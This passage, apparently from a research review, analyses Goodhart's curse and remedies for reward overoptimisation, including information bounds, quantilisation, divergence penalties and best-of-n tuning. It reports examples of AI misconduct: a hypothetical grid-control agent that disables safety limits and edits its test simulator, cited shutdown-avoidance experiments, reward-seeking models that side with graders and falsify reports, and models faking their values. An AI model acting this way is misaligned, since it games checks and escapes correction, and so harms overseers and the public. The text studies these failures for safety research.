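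Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network falls over, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The primordial value is the best expected result of an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward function chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random reward function might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. In the cases that concern them, the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher.

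A catastrophe is expected performance below a safety threshold somewhere between the two. The threshold can be as high as today's value, in which case even a slight loss would count as a catastrophe.

One example of a serious case is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The proxy score improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows. An agent acting at random could hardly get a code change accepted.

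The main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if expected performance is to reach the threshold. It uses three quantities:

- s is the safety threshold.
- b is a baseline term, the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward function.
- a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face.

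The bound is then

information ≥ (1/a) · [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))].

The part in square brackets is a KL divergence, in bits because the logarithms have base 2. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, it is 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

| Threshold (s) | Baseline term (b) | Attainability (a) | Minimum information |
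|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5,600 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5.5 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 5.6 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 4.7 bits |

The requirement is much more sensitive to attainability than to the baseline term. It grows a millionfold when attainability is a million times smaller, but only by a factor of about 2.4 when the baseline term is a hundred times smaller.

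A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach outcomes in only one of them. The designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which group that is, so the proxy needs a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first in each group. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% takes 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists enough safe outcomes for at least one of them to be possible.

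The first requirement in the table is fairly modest, at about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. A yes-or-no comparison conveys at most one bit, so meeting this requirement would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, about eight times as many as Aouad and colleagues used. The requirement of 2.3 trillion bits would take nearly 300 answers from every person alive. The theorem can't be used to tell which figure is closer to reality, because nobody has measured how attainable real-world outcomes are.

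Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in 2,700 is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 11 bits, however long its full description is. It would take terabytes only if almost every conceivable outcome were unsafe. That might be true if the outcomes include every possible stream of data, most of which would be noise. But people would reject nearly all of those for the same reason, whereas the theorem assumes that they judge each outcome separately.

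### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help, a result they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer may convey, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, gives a better expected result than the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that policies that looked equally good in advance sometimes differ in what they actually achieve.

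The proof uses a proxy equal to a small fraction of the true reward plus independent normal noise. This proxy contains very little information, but it still slightly favours better policies. When the optimisation pressure is close to zero, the true value rises in proportion to that fraction and to how much the policies differ.

Suppose two policies have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy is a tenth of the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the policy with the higher proxy score gets the better one 50.6% of the time. This raises the expected true reward from 0.5, which a random choice would give, to 0.501.

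The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement, but possibly a tiny one. The guarantee is for a specially constructed proxy, so it may not hold for the proxy a developer actually has, and the theorem does not identify the right amount of pressure. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that there will be "valuable outcomes" if developers constrain capabilities by the right amount.

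If the conditions of both theorems hold, optimising the same proxy first helps and then, at full strength, causes a catastrophe. The noise in the proxy is the harmless kind from the normal model. The harm arises because a strong optimiser abandons the ordinary policies that gave acceptable results and chooses among outcomes that are mostly bad.

### What if similar outcomes have similar values?

The main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But people and machine-learning systems can use what they learn about one outcome to judge similar ones. For example, they can infer that someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts.

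A second theorem partly allows for this. It groups outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and different cells remain independent. The bound keeps the same form, except that *a* now refers to the most attainable cell. A cell counts as attained if any outcome in it occurs.

The number of bits the proxy needs then depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments. For example, a cell might contain 10 million outcomes, each attainable in one environment out of a million. If they are all attainable in the same environments, the cell is no more attainable than a single outcome, and the proxy still needs 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently of one another, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one, and the proxy needs only 2.3 bits.

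Marklund and colleagues argue from the first case that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. They are right that similar outcomes often face the same obstacles, but some broad kinds of outcome, such as "the grid works about as well as last year", seem achievable in nearly every environment. However, such a broad category may also include bad outcomes. For example, a grid that has had no power cuts because someone disabled its safety limits would look much like one that is running well.

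The argument depends on whether designers can describe a category broad enough to be reachable almost anywhere and narrow enough to contain only safe outcomes. If they can, the minimum information required by the theorem is very small. Meeting that minimum would not prove the objective safe, because 2.3 bits might be far less than is actually needed.

### What if people revise the objective?

The theorems also assume that the designer never changes the proxy. In the simplified version with a million groups, suppose that the agent finds out which group it can reach and asks the designer about it before acting. The designer then has to convey information about only one group instead of a million, so the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

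Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer who updates the proxy should do better. The designer can comment on what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of or look for other evidence of what the designer wants. The researchers leave open when such updates would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

People already revise measures that fail, as dairy breeders did when they added fertility to their index. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems did little harm in most known cases where they exploited a flawed reward, and that designers could usually fix the reward afterwards. This is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary overoptimisation must end badly.

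The main reply is that a more capable system leaves people less opportunity to correct it. A designer can fix any particular failure after noticing it, but there may be too many possible failures to rule out beforehand, and one of them might be irreversible. Cow fertility declined over decades, and people could see it happening. In Yudkowsky's example, however, the AI has stopped treating objections as evidence by the time anyone has a reason to object.

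Maier and colleagues add that strong optimisation may itself favour systems that resist human control and correction, because a system can usually score higher if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and gains resources, whatever that goal is. They cite controlled experiments in which AI models tried to avoid being shut down. These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often people would fail to correct them in practice.

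Maier and colleagues conclude that severe harm is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. They reason that nobody can write human goals down exactly, so nobody can measure how heavy the error's tail is or find the turning point in advance. They therefore call for a limit on optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. Not knowing how heavy the tail is gives a reason for caution, especially if the harm would be permanent, but it is not evidence that the tail is heavy.

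### When optimising a proxy is the best choice

Armstrong argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some apparent cases of Goodhart's curse are not mistakes. In his example, a robot stands between two squares, one on its left and one on its right. It knows that one square is worth 1 point per turn and the other nothing, and it assigns a 50.1% probability to the left one being valuable. Because it can't learn more, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

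The robot does better by staying on the left than by constantly walking back and forth, even though letting a tiny difference in probability rule out the other side completely looks like a bad case of overoptimisation. Staying on the left earns 50.1 points on average in 100 turns, while walking back and forth would earn only about 25, because the robot would spend half its time in the middle. Someone who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to this policy beforehand, if the robot was equally likely to end up favouring either side.

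Armstrong concludes that people fear such behaviour because they know something about their values that the example leaves out, such as that returns diminish. Suppose that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(1 + log n). After 100 turns on the left, another is worth only 0.18, while an early turn on the right is worth up to 1. The robot's best policy is now to keep returning to both squares, as long as it gives each a non-zero probability. The school that divided its time between reading and science had the same reason to avoid extremes.

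Compromises can also help. If a third square earned 0.7 points per turn when the left square is correct and 0.5 when the right square is correct, the robot would stay there and expect 0.60 points per turn. If the third square instead earned 1.5 and −0.1, the robot would expect 0.70 and still choose it, even though it would lose 0.1 points per turn if the right square were correct. Small mistakes about values do less damage when good compromises exist, and more when the possible values are directly opposed.

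In Armstrong's view, people need not worry unduly about the curse under four conditions:

- The AI averages over possible reward functions instead of picking the most likely one.
- The true reward function is among them, and the AI does not give it an unfairly low probability.
- The AI puts the reward functions on a common scale, so that it does not favour one merely because high scores are easy to get.
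- The AI takes any diminishing returns into account.

The second condition is the hardest to meet, as Armstrong acknowledges, because people's real values are complicated and learning systems tend to favour simple explanations. Demski doubts that this condition holds for Bayesian reasoning in general, and Yudkowsky's false target T violates it. Armstrong's example disproves the claim that optimising an uncertain proxy as hard as possible is always a mistake, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build an AI that meets his conditions.

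A commenter questioned the fourth condition too. The exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to learn, and if the AI averages over several possible rates, the functions whose returns diminish most slowly may dominate the average. Rescaling the functions first could reduce this problem, but the AI would still need a reasonable idea of the true rate.

### Are small errors in values dangerous?

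Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that an AI's values do not have to be perfect. People want different things, and the same person might reach different conclusions after reflecting on different occasions, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other person. The important question is how close to human values an AI's values need to be, and she thinks nobody knows the answer.

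Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. He pointed out that leaving out one element, such as the dislike of boredom, could lead to a future that repeats a single perfect moment forever. She replies that his example removes an element completely, while a system that learns from many examples usually makes much smaller errors. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI systems trained on photographs almost never produce one. More data should reduce the errors further.

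The comparison with faces is good evidence that AI systems can learn complicated human concepts, but weaker evidence about optimisation. An image generator produces typical faces, which are close to the photographs it learned from. The curse concerns a search for whatever scores highest, which can be very far from those examples. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, whom Marklund and colleagues cite, found that neural networks confidently label images that people can't recognise. A system can therefore judge ordinary examples well and still give its highest scores to meaningless ones.

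Another reply is that similar values can lead to very different extremes. A passage collected in AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness and minimise suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups think and live in much the same way, but with enough power, one would fill the universe with bliss and the other would prefer it empty. If so, being inside the human region is not very reassuring, because two people in that region might each regard the other's ideal future as a disaster. Grace partly anticipates this, and answers that the problem would then be more general than AI.

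In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument for risk avoids them. Grace herself names a more serious exception, which is that training might produce a system that only pretends to share the values it was trained on. Its real values could then be arbitrarily different.

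Her other objection is that a capable system need not search for the highest possible score. She imagines a house-cleaning robot built from a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house but never look for strange new ways to make it tidier. Customers may prefer such systems, because a relentless maximiser would be hard to use safely even for small tasks. On this view, AI can become much more useful without applying much more optimisation pressure to a single proxy.

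### Does longer training change what a model pursues?

Whether Grace is right depends partly on what training does to AI systems. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scored well. The resulting model may repeat that behaviour, or it may learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. In the second case, the model itself searches for high proxy values, including in situations that did not occur in training.

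Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second pattern reward-seeking. In one of their tests, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Such cases are suggestive, but models don't always write down their reasons and may distrust what they read in a prompt. The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact style of code, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on the reverse, then compared how often each copy used list comprehensions. If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage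 points would show that the model sided with the grader. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap.

In this test, later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. When the test set users against developers, with no grader involved, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. This makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing the invented documents.

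The same pattern appeared in two tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. In the other, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost, while the early version's depended on this much less.

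Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. An open model that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, which had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly, changed much less.

This is good evidence that training made o3 more responsive to its grader in that run, but it is not evidence that the real quality of o3's work fell, because a model that follows its grader does well wherever the grader is right. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Differences in the training or between the two tests could explain this.

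Van der Weij and colleagues propose a general account of such changes in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their mathematical framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and they report that experiments with several training set-ups support it. Most arguments about these pressures are still qualitative, and they aim to give researchers a common way to test them.

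*Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model practises 100 times on one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward every time, and so can reward-seeking. If the model instead practises once on each of 100 different tasks, each task-specific trick can earn a reward only once, while reward-seeking can still earn one every time. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

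Varied training would also strengthen a general habit of doing what the user intends, as long as graders reward it. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, by Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that training for traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. Longer and more varied training can therefore spread good tendencies as well as bad ones. A reward-seeking model has an advantage over a well-intentioned one only where the grader makes mistakes, because there it earns rewards that an honest model would miss.

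### What would settle the dispute?

Stronger search does not always end in harm. The normal model and Armstrong's robot are counterexamples. The remaining dispute is about very capable systems that optimise an imperfect objective in a complicated world.

The most direct test would increase an agent's capability and the information in its objective together. Researchers could build simulated worlds in which they know the true reward, then measure how much information agents of different strengths need to avoid doing worse than an untrained agent. If the amount levelled off as agents improved, that would support Grace's view that a nearly correct objective can be good enough. If it kept growing with the number of outcomes the agent could bring about, that would support Marklund and colleagues. Pan and colleagues varied capability with fixed proxies, and Gao and colleagues mainly varied the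 proxies, so neither experiment shows how the information needed changes with capability.

The same worlds could test Yudkowsky's argument about caution. Researchers could check whether an agent, as it learns more, remains unsure about the really bad options or becomes confident about them first. They could also let designers correct the objective during the run, and record how often the designers notice a problem in time to reverse it.

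The clearest evidence for trained language models would come from repeating the reward-seeking test on many models while separately varying the length of training, the variety of tasks and the accuracy of the grader. Reward-seeking that increased with longer training even when the grader was almost always right would be much more worrying than reward-seeking that better grading removed.

None of these tests could fully refute Yudkowsky, who expects some errors to appear only in systems more capable than any yet tested. But his argument also implies that safeguards will fail more often as search gets stronger. If safeguards held up through many increases in capability, that would count against his argument, though less so if the next system could do things that no earlier one could.

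## Whether the fall can be foreseen or prevented

A developer who expects the goal to fall can select less strictly, penalise unusual options, stop when a more trusted measure drops, or repair the proxy as problems appear. Each remedy assumes something about the error. Bayesian shrinkage, for instance, corrects for noise of a known size but not for a feature that nobody thought to measure.

### Choosing at random from the top

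Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation as a safer alternative to maximising. A quantiliser ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and picks one of them at random. The base distribution might be the actions a person would plausibly take. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's summary of her article, gives the example of an AI that lowers cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. People would hardly ever do this, so a quantiliser would seldom do it either.

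Keeping the top fraction q makes each remaining option 1/q times as likely as before. If every option does some amount of harm that the proxy ignores, and this amount is never negative, then

expected harm after selection ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under the base distribution.

The limit is ten times the base level for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth.

In the example with rare flaws, the harm is the gap between the proxy and the goal, which is 12 for a flaw and 0 for everything else. It averages 0.012 over the base distribution, 0.12 in the top tenth and 1.2 in the top hundredth. The last two averages equal the limit because both selections keep every flaw. Subtracting them from the expected proxy values, 0.96 and 1.10, leaves an expected goal of 0.84 for the top tenth and −0.10 for the top hundredth. Keeping about the top 15% gives the highest expected goal, 0.85. Best-of-n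 never gets above 0.80.

Quantilising over the top tenth of options does better than taking the best of ten draws. Neither method makes any option more than ten times as likely as before, and both select a flaw about 1% of the time. But the ordinary options they select average 0.95 under quantilisation and only 0.91 under best-of-ten, because sometimes all ten draws are mediocre. Taylor proved more generally that, among methods that never make an option more than 1/q times as likely, the quantiliser achieves the highest expected proxy value.

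The limit applies to one decision at a time, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Ten successive choices, each from the top tenth, can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it would otherwise be. If the harms add up, the total is still at most ten times its base level. But if the harm comes from the combination of actions, as when many ordinary trades together crash a market, the limit on each choice gives almost no protection.

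### When quantilisation is the right choice

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy gives the best guarantee under different assumptions about the error. He assumed that people demonstrate the task, and that the proxy overrates their demonstrations by no more than a known amount k on average. The best strategy then depends on how wrong the proxy can be about a single action:

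- If the proxy can overrate actions without limit but never underrates them by much, quantilisation gives the best guarantee.
- If it can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a fixed amount, either pure optimisation or pure imitation of the demonstrations is best.
- If it can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

In the last case, the demonstrations may be good on average only because a few low-scoring actions do enormous good. A quantiliser discards those actions and may keep high-scoring ones that do enormous harm.

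Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In the first, the aim was for a car to reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, the aim was for a hopping robot to travel far without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In the third, the proxy was the score in a pinball game, which players were not supposed to raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned to imitate the human recordings with the highest proxy scores.

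In all three tasks, they did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, when they used the top 1% of recordings. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball task. A lack of data may explain the poor result there, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games, compared with 38 recordings for the hopping robot.

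Quantilisation works well against severe errors that ordinary behaviour almost never involves. It is wasteful when the error is ordinary noise, because a wider search would keep finding better options.

Quantilization is less reliable when people respond to the measure. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* suggests paying teachers a fixed bonus if their pupils' test scores pass a threshold, instead of paying more for every extra point. Good teachers who care about real learning could then earn the bonus without teaching to the test, though weaker ones might still teach to it. According to the reply, nothing guarantees a limit on false performance. If all the teachers exploit the test as far as they can, picking at random from those above the threshold doesn't help.

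### KL penalties and the tilted distribution

Developers who train language models more often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the proxy reward. If the penalty has weight 1/λ, the best possible result is a tilted distribution, in which the probability of an output x is

P(x) = Q(x) · e^(λU(x)) / Z.

Here Q is the original model and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger λ means a weaker penalty. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because that would require scoring every possible text, so training only approximates the tilted distribution.

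If the goal and the error are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, tilting raises the average of each by λ, so the goal keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

With heavy-tailed error, the factor e^(λU) grows faster than the tail shrinks, however small λ is. Z is then infinite, and no best distribution exists. This also shows why a model can gain an enormous proxy reward with almost no increase in KL divergence, as Kwa and colleagues proved. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

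A KL penalty can also do badly without heavy tails. In the rare-flaw example, the expected goal under the tilted distribution peaks at only 0.54, when λ is about 1.15, compared with 0.49 for a random pick. By λ = 5 it has fallen to −3.8. The tilt depends on the size of the score, so it raises the probability of flaws, which score 2, more than that of the best ordinary options, which score 1. At the peak, flaws are 5.3 times as likely as before the tilt, but the best ordinary options are only 1.7 times as likely.

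Replacing each score with its rank removes most of this disadvantage. The highest possible score is then only slightly above the next, and the expected goal peaks at 0.79.

### Penalising where the agent ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to the usual penalty. One is to compare the situations that the new and old policies reach and the actions they take there, instead of the actions alone. A self-driving car that brakes slightly more than a human driver at every moment differs little in its actions, but it may end up blocking a motorway ramp.

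The other change is to replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

A penalty based on chi-squared divergence rises much more than one based on KL divergence when a model makes very rare outcomes far more likely. In the earlier example, where one output in 10,000 earns a reward above 100 million, the KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

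Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty of this kind gives a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part that matches the goal and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it on ordinary behaviour. A change in behaviour with divergence χ² can move the average of the remainder by at most √χ² standard deviations. If r is the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy, then

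gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r,

where both gains are in standard deviations.

Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and r is 0.9. Choosing at random from the top 20% has a χ² of 4 and raises the proxy by 1.40 standard deviations, so the goal must rise by at least 0.59. For the top 10% the guaranteed gain is 0.50, and for the top 1% the formula does not guarantee any gain. The real gain may be much larger, since these figures assume the least favourable remainder.

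The bound is useful because it doesn't require the error to be independent of the goal. The developer needs only the correlation on ordinary behaviour, which can be estimated from trusted scores for a sample of that behaviour. The estimate may still be poor if the errors that matter are very rare, and the bound fails if the error is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite.

In experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and language-model training, penalising a policy for reaching different situations from a reference policy led to a higher true reward than penalising it for taking different actions. The chi-squared version of the penalty was usually less sensitive to the penalty's strength than the KL version, and often reached a higher true reward. To estimate the divergence, the researchers trained a separate network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The results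 are good evidence that the penalty can prevent known failures, but weaker evidence of how much it harms performance when the proxy is sound.

The table compares the methods on the rare-flaw example, each at its best setting.

| Method | Best ordinary options become likelier by a factor of | Flaws become likelier by a factor of | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on scores | 1.7 | 5.3 | 0.54 |
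| Chi-squared penalty on scores | 3.6 | 10 | 0.71 |
| KL penalty on ranks | 9.4 | 9.5 | 0.79 |
| Best of nine | 8.9 | 9.0 | 0.80 |
| Random choice from the top 15% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.85 |

This order would change if very high scores reflected real quality. If the flaws were really worth 2, the value they are scored at, the methods that use ranks would achieve less of the benefit at the same divergence.

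### Predicting the shape of the curve

All the settings in the table depend on knowing where the goal peaks. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied when a peak exists and how to find it. They rank a model's possible answers by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and consider how the true quality, g(u), changes with rank. They then use the two ends of this ranking to predict the effect of stronger selection.

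| Quality among the lowest-scoring answers | Quality among the highest-scoring answers | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Immediate decline |

According to their theorem, the expected goal can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. As stated, this is too general. Suppose the bottom half of answers by score are worth 0, the next 49% are worth 1, the next 0.99% are worth 0 and the top 0.01% are worth 1. Best-of-n then raises the expected goal from 0.49 to 0.93 with six draws, lowers it to 0.06 with 500 and raises it to 0.99 with 50,000. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once from the lowest score to the highest,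 as in the rare-flaw example.

The condition on the lowest-scoring answers can also be misleading. If quality rises only over the bottom 5% of scores and falls over the rest, the table implies an early improvement, but choosing the higher-scoring of two draws already lowers average quality. For best-of-n, going from one draw to two raises average quality exactly when quality is positively correlated with score rank. A developer can check this correlation with a modest sample. The top of the score range is much harder to check because answers there are rare.

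To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues score a sample of answers with both the proxy and a more trusted measure. The expected goal for n draws is

∫ g(u) · n · u^(n−1) du,

and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the n at which this stops rising. The same sample therefore tests every amount of selection at once, without a separate experiment for each.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which imitates the tilted distribution by drawing n answers and picking one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. Another version of best-of-n draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. When the scores are ranks, it is nearly as efficient as the ideal KL penalty, because its KL divergence is within about 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score.

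The team tested the approach on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy perfect except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels reversed. Tuning found the peak when the gold reward rose and then fell. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, it was best not to select at all.

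These tests used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, far more trusted scores than most developers could collect. A small sample can make harmful optimisation look safe. In the rare-flaw example, 100 random options usually include no flaws, and HedgeTune would then recommend as many draws as possible.

A developer who knew the whole curve g(u) could pick answers with the score that corresponds to the highest quality, as in Neyman's example of health treatments, instead of stopping at the peak of the expected goal. But this requires much more exact knowledge than choosing n does.

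### Stopping by a trusted measure

When researchers can't predict the peak, they can look for it during training by recording a trusted score, such as expert judges' ratings, at several points and keeping the version that scored highest. This works whichever of the five explanations applies, as long as the trusted score reflects the harm and the harm is reversible. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't need a trusted score, but it does need an upper bound on how far the proxy is from the true reward.

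Detecting a fall can take many judgements. In the rare-flaw example, the expected goal is 0.80 with nine draws and 0.74 with 20. Flaws that appear once or twice in 100 choices cause almost all of this drop, so a developer would need about 3,000 trusted scores at each setting to distinguish it clearly from chance. A sudden change of strategy, like those in Pan and colleagues' larger agents, may also happen between two checks.

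A trusted measure becomes less reliable each time developers use it to make a choice. Using it once to decide when to stop has little effect, but ten successive choices of the better of two versions can select among as many as 1,024 possible systems. If all of these were equally good and the developers reused the same test questions, the winner's score could overstate its quality by about three standard errors. The measure is then a second proxy, and the search will also favour systems that exploit its systematic errors, such as a judge's tendency to overrate confident answers.

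New test questions correct the error due to chance, but they don't remove the judge's weaknesses. Wahi therefore recommends preserving evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised. A team could use one measure for daily decisions and keep another, ideally with different judges, for a final check. If a system fails that check and the team keeps revising it until it passes, the final measure becomes a target too.

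### Several reward models and pessimistic scores

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree, for example by using the lowest score. Soon after Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation, Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles reduced it. Eisenstein and colleagues also found a reduction, but the ensembles did not eliminate the problem.

How much an ensemble of reward models helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each model has a one in ten chance of overrating a certain kind of bad answer. If the mistakes are independent, five models will all overrate it only one time in 100,000. If the models learned the same mistake from the same data, all five will still overrate it one time in ten. An ensemble therefore works well against errors caused by chance differences in training, but poorly against errors caused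 by a feature missing from the preference data.

Taking the lowest score is a simple form of pessimism, which rates an uncertain option by a cautious estimate rather than an average one. Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n suffers from overoptimisation when n is large. They proposed a pessimistic alternative that uses rejection sampling, which draws answers and accepts or rejects each by a rule. Khalaf and colleagues object that such methods need extra answers or estimates of further quantities, such as a divergence, and so take more computation than tuning best-of-n.

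Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that training on the most likely reward function can fail where training on a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the comparisons include enough of the behaviour that a good policy would show. Pessimism then steers the search away from answers that the data don't cover. It can't help with an answer that the model wrongly classifies as familiar, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about.

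### Correcting the proxy with fresh judgements

Repeated correction can reveal flaws that a one-off check of ordinary options would miss. In the rare-flaw example, developers who judge 100 random options will probably see no flaws. They can expect to see nine or ten in 100 options selected by best-of-100, because the search favours options that the proxy overrates.

Suppose the developers can now recognise this type of flaw and correct its score. If a second type, a hundred times rarer, remains, the peak rises from 0.80 to 0.98. The developers could then search harder, judge the new selection and correct the proxy again.

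This may also be a better use of judgements than collecting more of them in advance. Aouad and colleagues prove that extra comparisons bring little gain, but their proof assumes that nobody chooses the comparisons after seeing which answers matter. They leave the study of comparisons collected in response to the model's behaviour to future work.

Repairs can also create problems. Wahi points out that once developers revise the evaluator, the system adapts to the new version, so a defence that worked against a fixed scorer may stop working. Wahi also reports an incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules. When developers are optimising a written prompt, they can compare versions and restore an earlier one, though the effects of a small change in wording may be hard to predict.

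### Is a bounded loss enough?

Yudkowsky expects a powerful search to exploit errors in the safeguards as well as in the proxy. Gordon Worley, who also writes about AI alignment, argues that the problem affects any choice based on an observation instead of the goal itself. Human approval, a learned model of people's values and a correction for bias are all observations or estimates, so optimising with any of them can favour its errors. He thinks milder optimisation reduces this effect without removing it, and that optimisation mild enough to be safe may be hardly better than choosing at random.

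The rare-flaw example answers the last point. Choosing from the top tenth gives 0.84, compared with 0.49 for a random pick, although the bias remains. Critics also point out that the curse applies to someone choosing apples in a shop, who may be slightly disappointed but isn't seriously harmed.

Worley allows that a mild method could help if it put a finite limit on how far results can depart from the goal. Quantilisation provides such a limit under Taylor's assumptions. The limit depends on the fraction kept and on how much harm ordinary behaviour does, so a more capable search can't exceed it. But someone has to supply a base distribution that is safe enough. A distribution that an AI learns by imitating people may include disastrous actions that no person would take.

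A finite limit on risk may still be too high. If one ordinary action in a million would be disastrous, choosing from the top tenth raises the risk to at most one in 100,000. That may be acceptable for a single engineering decision, but a system that made 100,000 such decisions a day could cause a disaster every day without exceeding the limit.

Worley also doubts that people will have time to correct mistakes, because he expects AI to improve very quickly once it can improve itself. A critic replies that the first systems to surpass humans may level off well short of unlimited optimising power, in which case safeguards would need to be good but not perfect. For a system of fixed ability, developers can choose the fraction to keep, test it and correct the proxy between uses. If a system's abilities grow between checks, it may find actions that were impossible when developers chose the base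 distribution and measured its risks.
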